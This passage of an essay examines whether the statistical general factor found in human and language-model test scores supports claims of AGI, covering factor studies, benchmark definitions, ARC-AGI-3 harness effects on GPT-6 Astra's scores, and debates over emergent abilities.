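In Thomson's model, the factor can measure the total strength of a person's 1,000 processes. Each test correlates with that total at 0.77, exactly as it does with the factor. However, the total is only a sum, and nothing in the person's head uses it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *psychometric* g, the statistical regularity, which Thomson accepted, from *psychological* g, a single capacity that causes the regularity, which he denied.

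Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A large vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, for example, and good reasoning makes it easier to work out what unfamiliar words mean. In their model, ability $i$ eventually settles at

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the level it would reach without help and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ contributes to it. Suppose there are three abilities whose unaided levels are unrelated and equally variable, and set every $M_{ij}$ to 0.24. The mature abilities then correlate at about 0.61, although the children had no general ability to begin with.

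Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's 2016 process overlap theory resembles Thomson's model, except that tests do not sample processes at random. Many tests require the same few executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, while each specialised process is used in only a few tests. Somebody with weak executive processes will fail many kinds of problems, however good their specialised verbal or spatial skills are.

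Those who believe in a single cause have suggested several candidates. Spearman spoke of "mental energy", Arthur Jensen of processing speed or neural efficiency, and others point to a network linking the parietal and frontal regions of the brain. All four explanations fit the correlations, but they differ about what should happen when somebody improves a part of the system:

| Explanation | Why tests correlate | Expected effect of an improvement |
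|---|---|---|
| One underlying cause | One quantity feeds into every test | Raising that quantity raises all scores, roughly in line with their loadings |
| Sampling | Tests happen to share small processes | Strengthening a process helps only the tests that use it |
| Mutualism | Abilities support each other's growth | Raising one ability gradually raises the others |
| Process overlap | Many tests need the same executive processes | Better executive processes help widely, better specialised ones narrowly |

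Other evidence for g is impressive but doesn't show whether Spearman's theory or Thomson's is right. Krakauer cites findings that g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and that the g factors from different test batteries correlate above 0.95. Both theories predict this agreement between batteries. If two batteries each contain twenty tests of the kind Thomson imagined, their overall scores correlate at 0.97, because both come close to measuring the same total. That total could also predict how well somebody does at work.

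### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner rejected the single factor. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, and two concerned with understanding other people and oneself. His evidence came more from unusual cases than from test scores. Brain damage can destroy speech but leave musical ability intact, and some people with severe general difficulties draw or calculate brilliantly.

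Psychometricians reply that tests of linguistic, logical and spatial ability correlate substantially, which is hard to explain if these abilities are separate intelligences. John Carroll's survey of factor studies accommodated specialised abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Unusual cases don't refute such a hierarchy. People with long arms tend to have long legs, even though someone can lose an arm in an accident without any effect on their legs.

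The reply is weaker for musical and bodily abilities, which correlate less strongly with the other tests. Many psychometricians prefer to call these abilities talents. That may be sensible, but not counting poorly correlated skills as intelligence makes g look more general than it is. The factor covers the abilities psychologists chose to test, and their choice reflected what schools and employers cared about.

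Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes a related objection in Scientific American. He regards intelligence tests as snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. He notes that secondary-school pupils now pass calculus classes that were beyond almost anyone a few hundred years ago, but that this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. This is a good reason not to compare people across centuries by their scores. It doesn't explain why scores correlate among people who grew up at the same time, unless some of them get more of everything the tests reward, such as good schooling, in which case the common cause would lie largely outside the mind.

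### Differences between people

Even if one cause explained all the differences between people, it would not follow that each person has a "general intelligence" that does their thinking. Denny Borsboom, a psychologist who works on the theory of measurement, has argued that a factor describes how people vary and need not exist within any individual. For example, people who type fast also tend to make few errors, because they have had more practice, so a sample of typists would show a general "typing ability". But when one of them speeds up, she makes *more* errors, which is the reverse of the pattern across typists.

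Something similar may hold for thinking. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can be in tension: young children learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. As children grow up, they get better at planning but lose some of that flexibility. Planning and flexibility could still be positively correlated among children of the same age.

If a thousand identical copies of one person took a set of tests, their scores would not differ, ignoring chance variation, so there would be no common factor. Every copy could still reason, remember and speak, so the factor can't be what makes them able to do these things. A g score measures where a person stands relative to others, and two people with the same score may have got there differently. In Thomson's model, they can have the same total strength but be strong in entirely different processes.

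### The factor in language models

There are now enough language models for researchers to analyse their test scores as they would people's. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found one strong general factor and a much weaker one for knowledge and reading. They had expected four narrower factors, as in humans, but the data didn't fit that structure. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced benchmark scores to a few principal components and used these to predict how well models would do on other tasks.

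Most of the later studies find a dominant first dimension:

- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort.
- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used 156 models from the same leaderboard, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, so their result is not fully independent of Zhu's.
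- *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a very wide battery of 950 metrics, but for only 14 models.
- Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave models text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists use with people, such as repeating digits backwards.

| Study | Models | Tests | First dimension's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (factor) |
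| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (component) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% (component) |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 | 80% (component) |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% (component) |

Most of these figures are well above the 40 to 50 per cent that Ilić and Gignac give for human g. Krakauer's 90 per cent is partly due to using only five tests, and several of the studies include few models, but there is no doubt that models that do well on one popular benchmark usually do well on the others.

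The number of factors is less certain. Analysts often compare the components from the real data with those from random or shuffled data, and keep only those that are clearly larger. Zhu keeps one factor by this rule, and Hou and colleagues keep two. Zhu notes that another group, using a looser rule, found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the earlier studies to unmet preconditions for this kind of analysis, including sufficiently diverse tests.

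### Epoch AI's index and "Claudiness"

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on one numerical scale, using the values that best reproduce the observed scores. The method can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models and benchmarks link them.

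The method assumes a single dimension, so the evidence for one is how well the index fits the scores, not the fact that the index exists. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test. However, some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, and Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost anything.

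Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of AI models' benchmark scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was borderline significant. The paper describes the second as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and also bad at mathematics. Agentic tasks require a model to take many steps with tools, such as operating a computer. The models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5.

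A "Claude-y" model described as "bad" at mathematics could still be good at it, but worse than its overall level would suggest. The second component has to be uncorrelated with the first, so if the first gives positive weight to everything, the second must mix positive and negative weights. The same arithmetic undermines one of Krakauer's conclusions. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, he found mostly negative correlations and took them as a sign that models lose some of one ability when they gain another. But his first component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. The remainders must then add up to about zero for every model, so their average correlation must be about −0.25 if all five vary equally. Krakauer found −0.24. Mathematics and science questions stay positively related after the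 subtraction, which may still mean something, but we should expect the negative average even without trade-offs between abilities.

### What makes the models' scores rise together

Epoch distinguishes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

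Several features of the data could produce a common factor even in a contingent world.

Krakauer found that release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. If it explains 60 per cent in two benchmarks that otherwise have nothing in common, they will correlate at 0.6. Date does not explain all of the shared variance, because after he removed the trend the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Zhu's corresponding adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the margin of error included no drop. As Zhu points out, removing the effect of date also removes real progress, so neither adjustment separates a calendar effect from a real general improvement.

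Larger models do better on most tests. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that correcting Kearns's data for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. In Hou and colleagues' data, the first component correlates at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and removing the effect of size reduces the component's share of the variance from 39 to 27 per cent.

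Model size could explain the correlations between test scores without increasing any general ability. In the way Thomson imagined, a network with ten times as many parameters may have room for many more small, independent skills, and would then score higher on every test that samples them. Some would still say that the link with size vindicates the factor, because if psychologists discovered that one measurable feature of the brain explained most of human g, they would think they had found its cause.

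*Training data.* Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and they know which benchmarks their customers will look at. A richer developer can buy more data for mathematics, coding and law at once. None of these factor studies isolates the effect of training data, but experiments could. A developer might train two models that differ only in whether their data include computer code, and then test whether their scores also differ in mathematics or law. Researchers cannot raise the same child twice, so the rival explanations ought to be easier to tell apart in machines than in people. Epoch suggests a cheaper check: find an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and see whether it correlates with the general dimension. The difficulty is that outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on.

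*Choice of tests.* Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests include European history and American history, which correlate at 0.97, and three composites of general knowledge that correlate at 0.98 or more. None tests spatial ability, which is partly why they avoid calling their factor "artificial general intelligence". Hou and colleagues used about the same number of tests, but their first component accounts for only 39 per cent of the variance, a much lower share that the number of tests doesn't explain. The difference suggests that popular benchmarks measure more similar things than psychologists' tasks do. However, Hou and colleagues also tested different models, all with openly available weights, so the choice of tests may not explain the whole difference.

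The factor is useful for prediction in any case. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps, and predicted the scores on each from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. A label for a real kind should support this sort of inference, but here the inference extends only to other benchmarks on the same leaderboard and to models built in much the same way.

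### Two factors under one name

Even if test scores have a real common cause among humans and another among language models, the two causes could be different. The candidates for humans include neural efficiency, executive processes and abilities that strengthen one another as they develop. For models, they include the number of parameters, the amount and variety of training data, and the developer's budget.

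If the common factor were the same in people and models, we would expect test scores to correlate in much the same way in both groups. Hou and colleagues compared the two directly, but the evidence is thin. Among 345 people, tasks from the same psychological category correlated more strongly than tasks from different categories, by 0.16 on average. Models showed no such difference, but the gap between people and models was within the margin of error. The groups did differ clearly on one pair of tasks, remembering digits and naming colours despite a conflicting word, which had a correlation of 0.44 among models and only 0.06 among people.

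Test scores can form a positive manifold among people and another among machines without forming one when the two groups are combined. For example, arithmetic and handling objects might correlate at 0.6 within each group, while machines average two standard deviations better than people at arithmetic and two worse at handling objects. Pooling equal numbers of each would then give a correlation of −0.2. Each group would have a general factor on these tests but the combined group wouldn't, so ranking a machine against a person by "general intelligence" would mean using a dimension that doesn't apply across the two groups.

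"General factor" correctly describes both human and model test scores, just as "jade" correctly describes two different minerals. Each factor supports predictions about its own population, but what psychologists have learned about human g does not carry over to models merely because the statistics look alike. For example, people with high scores tend to do well in new jobs, but only studies of models can show whether the same is true of them.

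### A dimension has no threshold

Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed that AGI should mean the positive manifold instead of a human level of performance. This would give the term an exact statistical meaning, but one very different from what companies have in mind. General intelligence in this sense is present at every level of ability, as it is in people, so a population of weak models could show it as clearly as a population of strong ones. It would also be a property of the population, so we could not ask whether a single machine had become an AGI.

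The strength of the factor doesn't track ability either. Krakauer's first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the following six months, while average performance rose from 59 to 80 per cent. With only seven models in each group, the fall in variance explained may be due to chance, but it is mathematically possible for models to become more capable while the factor weakens.

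A factor score ranks individual machines from weakest to strongest. To divide them into kinds, we would need a point on the scale where something else changes, and factor analysis doesn't supply one. Even an apparent jump in the scores may mislead. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that such measures preserve the order of models but not the true distances between them. If we stretch the upper half of the scale, every model keeps its rank, but we can make the gap between the best model and the rest as large as we like. The units are also conventional. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, for example, rescales the values for mathematics and software to match the general index, so we can't use them to tell whether models have improved faster in mathematics than overall.

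## Whether benchmark scores can show that a line has been crossed

Factor analysis provides no cut-off for AGI, so anyone who announces that AGI has arrived has to take one from somewhere else, usually a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Whether a score marks a real division depends on what the tasks measure when a machine does them, and on whether anything besides the score changes at that point.

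### What a test measures

The simplest way to tie a label to a test is to define the label by the test. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means only the operations we use to measure it, and the psychologist Edwin Boring had already written that intelligence is what the tests test. An operational definition like this settles disputes quickly. If "AGI" means scoring 85 per cent on a certain exam, we can find out whether a system is AGI by giving it the exam. But a different exam then defines a different property, we can't ask whether either exam is a good test of AGI, and the label adds no information beyond the score.

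Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) uses the word "construct" for a property that no single measurement defines, such as anxiety or intelligence. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. To check this, researchers need a theory that connects the construct with other things they can observe. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should rise before surgery, fall after a sedative, and have little to do with vocabulary. If they don't, the test or the theory is wrong.

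Evidence that a test measures a skill comes from a particular population and may not carry over to another. Passing a law exam is some evidence of a person's legal skill because the same years of study usually produce both the answers and the ability to use them. A language model's training data may have included thousands of similar questions, so researchers have to check separately whether its correct answers come with the same skill. A score can also understate a machine's ability, for instance when a picture puzzle is presented as a long string of numbers.

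*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examines how carefully researchers do this checking. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Roughly half of the benchmarks targeted something with a vague or contested definition, such as "reasoning", and only 16 per cent of the articles used statistical methods to compare models. About 27 per cent relied on convenience sampling, which includes reusing questions from human exams. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam doesn't show how it would cope with awkward numbers. These findings mean that we can't assume a benchmark measures what its name describes, though they don't prove that any particular score is misleading.

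### Percentiles

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined levels of AI performance by comparison with people. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, a "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the scheme classed the language models of the time as "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that best fits earlier ideas of what AGI would be.

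These percentiles don't correspond to any natural break in human performance. When scores follow a bell curve, people cluster most densely around the median, so the threshold for "Competent" falls where a gap is least likely. On an IQ-style scale, moving from the 49th to the 51st percentile takes less than one point. "Superhuman" is a better candidate for a real boundary because it requires outperforming everyone rather than reaching a chosen percentile. But that still depends on who is alive, and a machine could lose the rating if a more gifted person came along.

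According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), DeepMind's framework of March 2026 divides general intelligence into ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators give unpublished tests to the model and to representative samples of people, then locate the model within the human range for each ability. DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle also offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of five abilities that existing benchmarks cover poorly. The resulting profile is more informative than a single level, but somebody would still have to decide how many abilities must reach which percentile before the model counts as "general".

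### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard, and counts an AI as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that person's. It scores AI systems out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on John Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
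|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58.

GPT-5's total depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If storing new memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, the total would drop from 57 to 51. The total also hides gaps, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system could score 90 and still be unable to store anything new, much like a person with amnesia. GPT-5's zero for memory storage seems to me more informative than the 57, because it supports a definite prediction that GPT-5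 won't learn on the job as a new employee does.

The figure of 100 is based on an imagined adult, and we would have to specify that adult's education and permitted tools. We know of no score between 57 and 100 at which anything else changes. The ten abilities also come from correlations among people, so they may not apply to language models. Ilić and Gignac looked for a similar structure of narrower factors in language models and didn't find it.

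### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are based on Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. On this approach, AGI is close when nobody can find such tasks any more. This criterion has the advantage of not needing a pass mark, but it takes ordinary people as the standard and depends on how inventive the test designers are.

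The phrase "easy for people" also needs qualifying. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and scored 97 and 98 per cent. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each task, and at least two solved it. Some people can therefore solve every ARC-AGI-2 task without training, though not necessarily the same people each time, and a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

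ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At its launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Scores depend on the number of actions compared with a human baseline, which was then the second-best of ten first-time players:

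$$\text{score on a level} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{machine actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the human took 10 gets 1 per cent for it, and one that takes fewer than the human gets no bonus. Later levels count for more. An overall score of 63 per cent could therefore come from an agent that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human, or from one that matched the human on levels carrying 63 per cent of the weight and failed all the others.

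The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 is well above the average person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games. "Human level" on this test could therefore mean 48 or 100 per cent, depending on whether we use the average tester or the baseline.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how much the choice of definition matters by applying several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, human-style ability profiles or learning efficiency did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence about replaced workers, which nobody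 had supplied. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The individual verdicts may therefore be out of date, but better evidence alone seems unlikely to make the definitions agree.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the world to the AGI era and said in an interview that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang's declaration followed three days later, but 吴 notes that he had already said on a podcast in March that he thought AGI had been achieved. That was six months before Astra had any published results.

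ARC Prize had tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which decides what it sees, remembers and can do. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between one request and the next, and it compacts long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on games that are not public:

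| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra, using the adapter and no reasoning effort, beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

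OpenAI's results table put Astra's 99.9 per cent in the same row as 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with different settings. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement within months.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change and found that, with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. But the foundation declined to call it AGI. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and that it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was also impressed but not convinced that Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, has argued for years that AI needs explicit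 symbolic models of the world, and Astra had written itself compact notes of that kind while playing. He thought the main unknown was how robust the ability is.

The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. Proposed tests range from Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For some, including the imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had evaluated Astra directly on others. Marcus and Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks, of which a machine would have to complete eight.

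The AGI Society also distinguished the AGI claims from OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, which was announced within days of them. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra was then used to formalise and check it. A company can have several systems that together do many things without any one of them being general.

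Astra's results elsewhere were uneven. According to OpenAI, it scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on operating a computer. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. 吴 concludes that Astra rivals people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but often fails when the work is long and vague. That may well be right, but the percentages alone don't establish it, because the tests have different scales and an experienced office worker could score higher or lower than 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

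EconoTimes (2026) observes that Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 do not settle whether it meets OpenAI's own definition, which concerns economically valuable work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. On the version OpenAI cited, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The large gain on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came with almost no change in a broad average, though the firm released a harder version of the index the next day.

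The pattern continued in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC Prize confirmed the result, but does not state which harness was used. The model scored the same as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's coding index, and users complained that it repeated steps in loops and stopped during long tasks to ask odd questions. However, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of a 5.2-point gain on Agents' Last Exam. The model improved on its predecessor at professional work, but by much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score might suggest.

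### The model or the system

It is unclear whether the 99.9 per cent score measures Astra alone or Astra combined with other software. OpenAI had raised this issue in July, after Sol's poor results. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

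I find OpenAI's side of this fairly persuasive. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If an experimenter erased a player's thoughts after each move, we would expect the player to do badly, and we wouldn't conclude that they lacked intelligence. The adapter also wasn't written for these games, since OpenAI uses the same features in its products.

ARC Prize also reasonably holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and that only a common interface permits a fair comparison between companies. It now reports both results under separate labels because it sees them as answers to different questions. A further doubt comes from what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a serious weakness, such as a very long context window (the text a model can take in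 at once) in place of long-term memory. A summary that the harness passes along may be such a contortion, and might fail over months even if it works for a single game.

The boundary between a model and its software is partly a matter of convention, like the boundary between a person and their notebook. It matters more whether the software helps with tasks in general or contains the solution to one of them, which can be checked by trying it on unfamiliar tasks. In ARC Prize's launch tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter passes this check, because Astra did well with it on games that are not public.

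Other harnesses are harder to assess. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its own software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 per cent to 99.95. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and its significance depends on whether the games were public. If the result holds on private games, then an older, weaker model could also get a near-perfect score, and Astra's 99.9 per cent was not unique to it. ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG that let Astra run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so that result compares a model with tools to people without them.

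"Astra is an AGI" is therefore incomplete until somebody says which assembled system they mean. Even then, the comparison with people is incomplete, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within the game, not the computation between them or what the model took in during training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet. Astra may learn a new game in fewer moves than people do, but only after far more training than a person receives.

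### How a metric can create a jump

The scoring rule sometimes produces a sudden rise in a score that looks like the gap we would expect between two kinds of mind. For example, if a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $p^{20}$, assuming errors are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 20 | Success on the whole task |
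|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

As the model's accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, it gets on average fewer than two more steps right in every 20, but its success rate on the whole 20-step task rises from 12 to 82 per cent. Someone who saw only the success rate might think the model had acquired a new ability.

The jump still matters in practice. Few people would give a job to an assistant that completes it one time in eight, but many would if it succeeded four times in five. However, the accuracy per step at which the jump occurs depends on the length of the task, so no single level is the threshold for tasks in general. With five steps, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 per step succeeds 59 per cent of the time. With 200 steps, a model with an accuracy of 0.99 succeeds only 13 per cent of the time, and it would need about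 0.999 to succeed 82 per cent of the time.

Squaring has a similar but milder effect in ARC-AGI-3. If Sol and Astra had finished every level and only wasted actions, their Standard scores of 7.8 and 62.7 per cent would mean they took 3.6 and 1.26 times the baseline number of actions. An eightfold difference in score would then reflect a threefold difference in efficiency. ARC Prize's observations suggest that wasted actions don't explain the whole gap, because models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have grasped it, to play about as efficiently as people. That would be a real discontinuity within each game, but a model could still progress gradually from grasping few games to grasping most of them.

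The same issue is central to the dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) uses the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could therefore have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored near zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at that size. Wei and colleagues also warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress.

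Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that when a model's ability seems to jump suddenly with size, the scoring method is usually responsible. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right answer first. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with some correct digits, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. They also made "emergent abilities" appear in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

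Later work has revived part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even under a continuous metric. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) had already identified a mechanism behind one abrupt change. Early in training, small circuits form that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. At about the same time, the model becomes much better at using information from earlier in its input, and a bump appears in the training loss.

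Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about most of the published cases, but they didn't show that networks never change abruptly. Induction circuits are a better candidate for a difference in kind than any benchmark result, because the change shows up in several measurements at once and we know roughly what causes it. But it happens even in very small models that nobody would call general. To support "AGI" in the same way, somebody would have to find a change that persists across reasonable metrics and task lengths and brings many abilities with it.

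### What repeated success is good for

The pass mark on a driving test is a convention, and a candidate who just passes drives much like one who just fails. A pass is still decent evidence of how someone will drive on roads outside the test. Benchmarks can give similar evidence about machines if the tasks are ones their developers haven't prepared them for.

Suppose a system with a broad ability has an 80 per cent chance of passing each new test, and a system with narrow preparation has a 20 per cent chance. Each pass multiplies the odds of broad ability over narrow preparation by four, so three passes multiply them by 64. Someone who began by thinking narrow preparation ten times as likely should then think broad ability about six times as likely. This calculation holds only if the tests are independent. If they are so similar that preparing for one prepares a system for all of them, three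 passes provide no more evidence than one.

The ARC-AGI series is good evidence by this standard. Its designers made each version hard for the models of the time and kept part of each version private. Astra's reported scores are now 98.5 per cent on the first version, 95.0 on the second and at least 62.7 on the third. Anyone who still thinks models only repeat their training data has to explain how Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

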